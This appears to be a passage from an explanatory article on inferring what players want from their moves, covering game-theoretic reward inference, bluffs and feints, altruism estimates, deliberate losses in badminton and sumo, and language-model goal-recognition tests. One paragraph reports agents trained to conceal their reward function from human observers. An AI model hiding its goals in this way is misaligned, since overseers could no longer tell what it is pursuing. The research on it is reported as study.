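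Tian and colleagues tested their algorithm on 30 simulated interactions in each of two games. One was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost tried to stop Pac-Man from collecting dots, and the other had a car merging into an occupied lane. The rewards the algorithm learned correlated strongly with the true ones. It also outperformed rival methods in these tests, but the researchers treat that as little more than a sanity check, because the simulated players reasoned exactly as the algorithm assumes.

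They then used recordings of real drivers merging, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. One rival method treated every driver as level 1. The second treated one driver as the leader and the other as the follower. Each method used its learned rewards to recreate the test interactions.

| Assumption about the drivers | Decisions to yield or not reproduced correctly | Average distance from the real paths |
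|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred from the record | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| One leader, one follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The assumptions also changed what the drivers seemed to want. When the algorithm inferred their levels, the driver already in the lane appeared to care mainly about progress and comfort, while the merging driver balanced both with safety. When it assumed everyone was at level 1, both seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. A driver who expects the other car to give way can keep going and still care about safety, so if the algorithm is wrong about what the driver expects, it can infer the wrong reward.

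Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and the test covered only 15 interactions. The algorithm also treats a driver's level as fixed, although Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the upper hand at the start.

### Players who hide their aims

Poker players, unlike the players discussed so far, have a reason to mislead others about what they want. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player with a worthless hand bets 100. The bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so it gains chips on average if the opponent folds more than half the time. An observer who looks only at the cards may think the player loves gambling.

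A feint disguises a plan. Suppose chess players who plan to attack on the queen's side start by moving pieces there 90% of the time. If players who plan to attack on the king's side start the same way 10% of the time, the move favours a queen's-side attack by 9 to 1. If they feint more and start that way 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, and at 90% the move would not help distinguish the two plans.

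How much effort a player puts into each plan may not reveal which plan is real either. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee model an attacker who divides resources between a real attack and a feint. If the defender can learn little from the preparations, the attacker always puts more resources into the real attack. If the defender can learn a lot, the attacker feints only some of the time, but when it does, it puts more than half of its resources into the feint.

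Whether a feint succeeds also depends on the opponent. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy on D-Day. In many versions of its model, rational players fool opponents with limited reasoning and are not fooled themselves.

In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) study a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the true reward. Their example is an attacker breaking into a computer network. The attacker may want to get payment details or to disrupt the system, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender can't simply apply Bayes' rule to the attacker's moves, because the probability of a move under each goal depends on how often an attacker with that goal would feint, which the defender doesn't know either. Zhang and colleagues instead solve a related game in which the defender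 keeps a number for each possible goal rather than a probability. The defender can update these numbers from the attacker's moves and the state of the network, and use them to choose a defence that holds up against the worst-case attacker.

In simulations on randomly generated networks, attackers earned less reward against these defences than against defences based on earlier multi-player IRL, which learns a reward from past play and then treats it as fixed. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker must eventually stop deceiving and go after the real target. If so, late moves in a record should be better evidence of a hidden goal than early ones, as long as the record continues until the player acts on that goal.

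Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) built agents that choose their actions to conceal their reward function. In their study, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, human participants identified these agents' true rewards less reliably than those of an honest agent.

### Helping the other player

A player may also care about what happens to the others. Suppose someone in the dungeon hands a key to a partner. The player may want the partner to have it, or may just like handing things over. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these motives by writing each player's total reward as:

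total reward = own reward + λ × average of the other players' own rewards

λ is the player's level of altruism. At 0 the player is indifferent to the others, at 1 it cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and below 0 it wants the others to do badly.

With only one partner, the two motives can be impossible to tell apart. A second partner who wants different things can separate them. Suppose the player hands over the key 88% of the time to a partner for whom it is worth 3, and 73% of the time to a partner for whom it is worth 1. With α at 1, the logarithms of the odds are 2 and 1. If L is how much the player likes handing over keys, then:

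L + 3λ = 2 and L + λ = 1

So λ is 0.5 and L is 0.5. The player likes handing over keys and also cares about the partner.

In this example the analyst already knows what the partners want. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an analyst can infer everyone's rewards and altruism together. For a game with n players, the analyst needs n + 1 people and must see each in two different groups. For a two-player game, three people who play in all three pairs are enough. The two groups must also behave differently enough to satisfy a rank condition like the one for a single player in two environments. The analyst can then determine every λ exactly and every player's own rewards up to a constant.

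The proof assumes that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium with a known level of noise, and that each player knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards everyone. These are strong assumptions for people, who may help a friend and obstruct a rival.

In practice the analyst won't know the noise level, so Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed methods that work without it. Their best method estimates each player's strategy from the record, then favours rewards under which those strategies are close to good replies. They tested it with simulated players on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. The total amount of play was the same whether it came from one group or four. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one. Another method, which assumes equilibrium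 play, benefited less from the extra groups, with errors of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, but it was less reliable in four-player games.

They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver meals, and one wanted to do both. All were indifferent or slightly hostile to their partners. The best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.008 using data from all three pairs and 0.076 using data from only one.

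Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build new partners for the chefs, whose altruism they could set to any level. These partners behaved almost exactly like partners built from the true rewards. A rival method used observations of only one pair. Making its partners more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because they worked toward goals the chef didn't have.

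Chess players meet many opponents, but this variety doesn't help an analyst tell a kind player from a careless one if α is unknown and each player's own reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The total reward for a win is then 1 − λ, so a player with a λ of 0.5 and an α of 4 makes every move with the same probability as a selfish player with an α of 2. A player prefers to lose only when λ is above 1, as a parent might when playing a child.

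## Deliberate losses and goals outside the single game

A parent who plays to lose can still win if the child misses every chance. Stuart Russell and Stuart Armstrong disagree about how seriously to take such cases. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell imagined that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had wanted to lose every game he played. Even Kasparov's delight after a win would have been a failed attempt to look unhappy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this explanation, in which a player has reversed goals and always errs. Russell thinks no reasonable person would accept it.

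Armstrong replied in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. By his account, Russell had pointed to a game that Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to say Kasparov was trying to lose that game, with $700,000 at stake. But Armstrong has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter to give her confidence. He didn't want to make it too easy or obvious, and sometimes he couldn't get her to see the trick that would have beaten him.

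### What the two examples prove

Russell's argument rests on the meaning of "preference". Suppose Kasparov had often had an obvious checkmate in one move and had resigned every time. It would then make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Russell proposes assuming that people are minimally rational, meaning that they generally make the obvious choice when there is one. If someone keeps taking a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal, we shouldn't conclude that they prefer coal and are bad at choosing. An observer can start from easy choices like these and work back to harder ones.

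Assuming minimal rationality rules out the reversed Kasparov, who would have to fail at the easiest decisions as reliably as at the hardest. But minimal rationality is still a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires, and Russell thinks he and Armstrong differ mainly in emphasis.

When Armstrong tried to lose games to his daughter, he planned in the normal way towards an unusual goal, so his games don't support the idea of a reversed player either. He won anyway because the result also depended on what she noticed, which shows that an observer can't infer a player's goal from the result.

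The moves may be more informative. Suppose a strong player fails to play a mate in one 1% of the time when trying to win and 90% of the time when trying to lose. A missed mate then makes the odds that the player is trying to lose 90 times higher. For a champion playing for a large prize, those odds might start at 1 to 100,000 and rise only to about 1 to 1,100. For a parent playing a small child, they might start even and rise to 90 to 1.

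The same move therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on the observer's prior. Armstrong argues that an observer has to bring this knowledge to the game. He imagines Kasparov playing his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Real and Monopoly dollars are both colourful pieces of paper or cloth, and an observer can't tell from the notes alone which kind a person would want to win.

If we assume minimal rationality, an obvious choice shows what a player is trying to do at that moment, but not whether that goal is terminal. Armstrong wanted to lose because he wanted his daughter to enjoy chess. If losing had been enough, he could have resigned on the first move. Russell says in the same interview that to understand a choice, we need to know the commitments behind it. For example, he was answering questions because he had agreed to do the podcast, and he had agreed partly because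 he had written a book.

### When losing improves the draw

A tournament can give players a reason to lose a match. Suppose a badminton pair has already qualified for the knockout rounds. If they win their last group match, they will face a strong pair next and have a 30% chance of the gold medal. If they lose, they will have an easier draw and a 40% chance. With a reward of 1 for the gold medal and 0 for everything else, winning the match has a value of 0.3 and losing it has a value of 0.4, so losing is the better instrumental move. An analyst whose record stops at the end of the match might infer that the pair likes losing, which would be reward-value conflation.

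We could also learn something from a pair that tried to win in this situation. They might value the win itself at more than a tenth of a gold medal, not believe that the draw matters, or fear a penalty.

BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) describes a similar case at the London Olympics, in a women's doubles match between Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China and Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea. The winners would face another Chinese pair. If Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots, the crowd jeered, and the referee came onto the court to warn the players. The South Koreans won 21–14, 21–11.

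A second South Korean pair then beat an Indonesian pair in a similar atmosphere. The referee showed a black card, which means disqualification, but withdrew it when the Indonesians protested. All four pairs were disqualified the next day. The Badminton World Federation's *London 2012* (2012) lists the charges as "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and conduct that was clearly abusive or harmful to the sport.

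Jung and Kim were among the players accused of trying to lose, but they won their Olympic match in straight games. If the accusation was correct, their win didn't require any reversed decision-making, because one side has to win even when both are trying to lose. South Korea's coach said that the Chinese had started it.

Yu gave another explanation. She said that her pair had already qualified and wanted to save energy for the knockout rounds the next day. The two explanations predict much the same play in this match, but not in others:

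| Situation | If the pair wants an easier draw | If the pair is saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| Already qualified, and losing gives an easier draw | Tries to lose | Makes little effort |
| Already qualified, and winning gives an easier draw | Tries to win | Makes little effort |
| Must win to qualify | Tries to win | Tries to win |

Only the middle row clearly distinguishes them. The basic errors that the BBC reports look deliberate, and for players of this standard, getting a simple shot over the net is an obvious choice in Russell's sense. But losing quickly also saves energy. The federation could avoid the question because it charged the players over their effort, not their reasons.

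### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Two badminton matches are too few for a statistical test. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) analyzed more than 32,000 sumo bouts, nearly every bout fought in Japan's top ranks between January 1989 and January 2000.

Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, while seven wins lead to a drop. A typical win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about eleven. Duggan and Levitt estimate that a place is worth roughly $3,000 a year, so a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake in the last bout. A loss costs an opponent who already has eight wins only about $10,000. Both can gain if the opponent loses on purpose in return for money or a favour, so the opponent is the one suspected of doing so.

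About 26.0% of wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins and only 12.2% with seven. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout were independent, each figure would be 19.6%. To find out where the extra wins came from, Duggan and Levitt compared the same two wrestlers in different bouts. In its simplest form, their model is:

chance of winning = usual chance against this opponent + extra chance when only this wrestler needs the win

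The extra chance of winning was about 25 percentage points on the last day, 15 the day before and 11 the day before that. Five days from the end, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The usual chance is calculated from other bouts between the same two wrestlers, so a lasting difference in skill can't explain the result.

But extra effort could explain it, because a wrestler with more to gain may fight harder. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at the two wrestlers' next meeting. The one who had needed the win now won about 7 percentage points less often than usual. Wrestlers who had needed a win and got it won about 10 points less often in the next meeting than in the surrounding bouts, while those who had needed a win and lost showed no new drop. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. Returning a favour would produce this pattern, but extra effort in one bout would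 not explain doing worse in the next.

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as refusing to rig bouts. When two of the accused met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely to get it than when neither needed it. In bouts involving a wrestler named as clean, needing the win made no significant difference. A clean wrestler has as much reason to fight hard for an eighth win, so this is strong evidence against extra effort as the main explanation.

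The extra wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-rigging. The same happened when the opponent was in the running for a prize, but that is weaker evidence, because an opponent who wanted the prize would have fought harder anyway.

If rigging accounts for all the extra wins, half of the last-day bouts of this kind were rigged. The wrestler who needed the win would have won all of those and half of the others, or 75% in total. Two thirds of those wins would have been rigged, but the results don't show which ones. Other evidence can identify individuals, as in 2011, when text messages on wrestlers' phones exposed match-rigging and the sport's authorities punished those involved.

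The results reveal little about what the losers ultimately wanted. Duggan and Levitt estimate that the favours returned at the next meeting made up for only about two thirds of the extra wins. They think there must have been some other compensation, such as cash, but have no evidence of it. Some deals may have been between stables, the houses where wrestlers live and train. When wrestlers from two stables did well against each other in matches they needed to win, other wrestlers from those stables tended to do so too. A wrestler might therefore lose for money, for a future win or because the head of the stable expected it. Duggan and Levitt also consider kindness, but think it unlikely at a cost of $10,000.

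The method also works for other games. An analyst compares the same players when losing benefits them and when it doesn't, then looks for another situation in which the remaining explanations predict different behavior. Carlsen's resignation against Niemann is an easier case, since resigning on the second move is clearly deliberate. He played on against his other opponents and won the tournament, so the loss had to do with Niemann rather than a general wish to lose. The score sheet could not show his reason, but he gave it in a statement a week later.

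### Stopping at a personal best

Goals outside the single game can also affect when people play. Someone who only wants to win the next game has no reason to treat one rating differently from another. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, tested this with 133 million fast games that 70,000 people played on the Free Internet Chess Server. Players set a new personal best rating 284,000 times.

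Anderson and Green compared players whose latest win left them slightly above their previous best rating with players whose latest win left them slightly below it. Those who had passed their previous best were 4.5 percentage points more likely to stop playing for at least an hour, a relative increase of 20%. The increase was only 9% when the previous best had been set fewer than 20 games earlier. Players whose ratings had just passed a multiple of 100 were also more likely to stop, although a rating of 1601 represents almost the same skill as one of 1599.

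When a new best was within reach, people's results were also about 1 percentage point better than the trend at lower ratings would predict. Anderson and Green interpret this as effort, but they can't tell whether players concentrated harder, got help from a computer or chose overrated opponents. There was no such improvement near multiples of 100.

These patterns show that many players care about their ratings, but they don't show why. The server displays each player's current and best ratings to everyone, so players may want a high rating to impress others. They may also value it as a private sign of improvement, or enjoy it for itself. Stopping doesn't protect the personal best, which stays on the player's page after a loss. Anderson and Green think players stop because they would dislike falling back below their old best. But a player who sat down to beat a record may stop because they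 have done so.

Hiding players' ratings from everyone but themselves could test whether an audience matters. If players still stopped at new bests, the desire to impress others could not fully explain why. The answer may also differ between groups. *Personal bests and gender* (2024), which covers 22 million official games by more than 250,000 people, found that men and women behave very differently around their personal bests, both in how well they play and in whether they keep competing.

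### Several motives in one player

An online world offers many more things to want than a chess server. In World of Warcraft, players develop a character by fighting monsters and completing quests, alone or with others. Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, used a dataset that recorded the activity of more than 70,000 players every ten minutes over three years. They assumed that each player's reward was a weighted sum of five motives, and estimated these average weights:

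| Motive | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild, a lasting group of players | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to areas with group activities | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the session and number of days in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |

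The method first estimates how valuable each action would be to someone with only one of these motives. It then looks for the weights that bring the recorded actions as close as possible to the best available. Suppose a solo quest is worth 10 for advancement and 2 for teamwork, while a group dungeon is worth 4 and 8. If w is the weight on advancement and the rest goes to teamwork, the quest is better when:

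10w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w)

This holds when w is above 0.5, so a player who chooses the dungeon probably has a weight below 0.5. Each further choice narrows the range of possible weights.

The model correctly predicted 56.5% of players' choices of where to go next when it used all five motives, and 45.9% when it used advancement alone. That is good evidence that not everyone is trying to gain levels as fast as possible, but it doesn't show that the other four motives are terminal goals. A player may stay in a guild for the company or because the guild helps them through difficult dungeons, and may fight other players for enjoyment or for the equipment it earns. The labels also overlap, because visits to two kinds of combat area count towards both competition and teamwork.

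In November 2008, an expansion raised the highest possible level from 70 to 80, and the estimated weights on advancement and competition rose sharply. Wang and colleagues treat this as a change in the players' motivation. But players at level 70 may have wanted to advance all along. Nothing they did before the expansion could have earned another level, so their actions couldn't reveal that desire. The weights must also add up to 1, so an increase in one lowers the others even if players care about those as much as before.

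The model also does not reliably distinguish preferences from mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention players who spend hundreds of hours on solo quests but gain levels slowly. These players may enjoy the quests or may not know a faster way to level. Telling them about the faster way would help separate the two explanations, because those who carried on as before would probably be doing the quests for enjoyment.

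### Goals that players make up

Some players pursue only goals that the game doesn't reward. In Davidson, Todd and colleagues' *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), participants launched a ball into a scene containing bins, boxes, conveyor belts and portals, and invented their own goals. One awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Another gave points for reaching a bin but deducted 5 for touching a portal. The researchers collected 394 goals and asked participants to record at least six attempts at each.

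The researchers turned every goal into a short computer program that could score any shot. A shot has only a power from 1 to 100% and a direction in whole degrees, so a computer could try all 36,000 possibilities. They then modelled a noisily rational player for each goal. They gave some credit to shots close to a successful one, because someone who narrowly misses the basket was probably aiming for it.

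To test the method, the researchers used it to infer from one participant's shots which of several goals that participant had been pursuing. People had invented all of these goals for the same scene. The method beat chance with every number of options from two to eight. With four options, its accuracy was above 25% in all ten versions of the scenes. The method assumes that people always try for the best score, although some may have deliberately recorded a poor shot to show what it was worth.

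Even a perfect answer would identify a goal that a participant adopted because researchers asked for one. Participants received $8 and could earn a $3 bonus. A participant may have wanted only to get the ball into the basket while aiming, and not cared about it a minute later. If the researchers had left the game open after paying participants, anyone who kept shooting at the basket would have given better evidence of enjoying it.

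### Winning for the sake of the struggle

The philosopher Bernard Suits held that caring intensely about a goal for a short time is normal in games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole much more easily by carrying it, but golfers accept rules against this because they couldn't play golf without them.

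C. Thi Nguyen developed this idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which people struggle in order to win, from striving play, in which they try to win in order to have the struggle. Striving players want to win while the game lasts, since half-hearted play would spoil the struggle, but afterwards they can let go of the goal without feeling they wasted their time. Nguyen gives the example of the party game Twister, in which the fun is in falling over, but only if everyone is trying to stay up.

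A striving player treats winning as a terminal goal during the game, but adopts that goal as a means to a good struggle. An achievement player, who mainly wants to win, may make exactly the same moves, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from choices outside the game. Nguyen imagines finding a strategy guide for a game that he and his spouse enjoy playing together. An achievement player should read it, but a striving player may choose not to, because reading it would make the games one-sided.

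The choice of opponent is another clue. In Anderson and Green's data, players won 50% of games against equals, 62% against opponents rated 100 points lower and 73% against opponents rated 200 points lower. The rating system offsets this by giving less for a win over a weaker player and taking away more for a loss, so that the expected change in rating is zero whoever the opponent is. These motives therefore lead to different choices:

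| What the player wants | Preferred opponent |
|---|---|
| As many wins as possible | Someone much weaker |
| A higher rating | No preference on average |
| A close struggle | Someone about equal |

An analyst could use a preference for equally matched opponents as evidence of a player's goals only where players choose their own opponents. Even then, a player whose final aim is to win a tournament may prefer equals because close games are good practice.

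Striving players have little reason to throw a game, but they may make winning harder for themselves. Morphy often started games against weaker opponents without one of his knights or rooks. If a record of such a game left out the starting position, he would appear to have lost a piece for nothing.

### Asking a language model about the setting

Interpreting any of these games requires facts that aren't in the moves, such as the tournament draw or who the opponent was. It also requires assumptions about what people usually want in such settings. Armstrong suggested using language models to supply these assumptions, because they have learned from a large amount of writing about people.

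He tried this informally with GPT-3, an early language model. In both of his main prompts, Kasparov moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. In one, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the other, he was playing his young daughter, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. A reader repeated the test and got the same results from a version trained with human feedback, but the original version gave various unhelpful answers.

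This was a sensible use of context, but the second prompt made it easy by stating that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. The move was also the same in both prompts, so a program that ignored it and judged only by the setting would have passed. In terms of Bayes' rule, the test covered the prior but not the evidence from play.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Piamolini Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) reports a controlled test of whether language models can infer an agent's goal from its actions. The researchers gave four models the rules of a planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, along with a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions that a simulated agent had taken. For comparison, they used a conventional program that works out which steps every route to a goal must include, then counts how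 many have already happened. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked first.

| Share of actions shown | Conventional program | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. It apparently relied on its first impression of which goals were plausible, the weakness Armstrong's test couldn't detect. GPT-OSS used the evidence well and almost matched the conventional program. Its lead at 10% of the actions is partly misleading, because it named an average of 4.9 goals as joint favourites there, compared with 1.3 for the conventional program. Qwen 3.5, a small model, often returned no answer.

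The models may have done worse because they had to give their probabilities before explaining them. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the experiments, but much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can now do. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS is still a reason to check whether any model's answer changes when the player's actions change.

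Other recent tests are closer to game play but measure different things. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses a word game with a hidden spy. Five players receive the same word and one receives a different word, and everyone may be vague or misleading but may not lie about their word. The players then vote to remove someone. A model has to work out what the others intend, as a poker player does, but the researchers' rules already set everyone's objective. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026), models identify which game a short record of play comes from, rather than what the player wanted.

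A model may also infer an intention without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied how six models respond to messages whose purpose is unstated. The researchers could read the sender's intention from the internal activity of all six, but three didn't reliably act on it. If the same is true of games, a wrong answer about a player's goal doesn't always mean the model failed to infer it.

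None of these tests requires a model to judge whether someone lost on purpose. A test of that would have to vary the setting and the play separately. A researcher could describe a badminton match in four versions, in which losing either does or doesn't give an easier draw and the favourites make either ordinary errors or very basic ones. The names would have to be invented, because a model may remember what happened in London. Suppose the easier draw multiplies the odds of a deliberate loss by 50, and a pair that is trying to lose is 20 times as likely to make the basic errors as one that isn't. Together, the draw and the errors should multiply the odds by 1,000. A model that responds only to the draw would accuse any pair with a motive to lose, however hard they played. If it responds only to the errors, it would also accuse pairs who were just playing badly.
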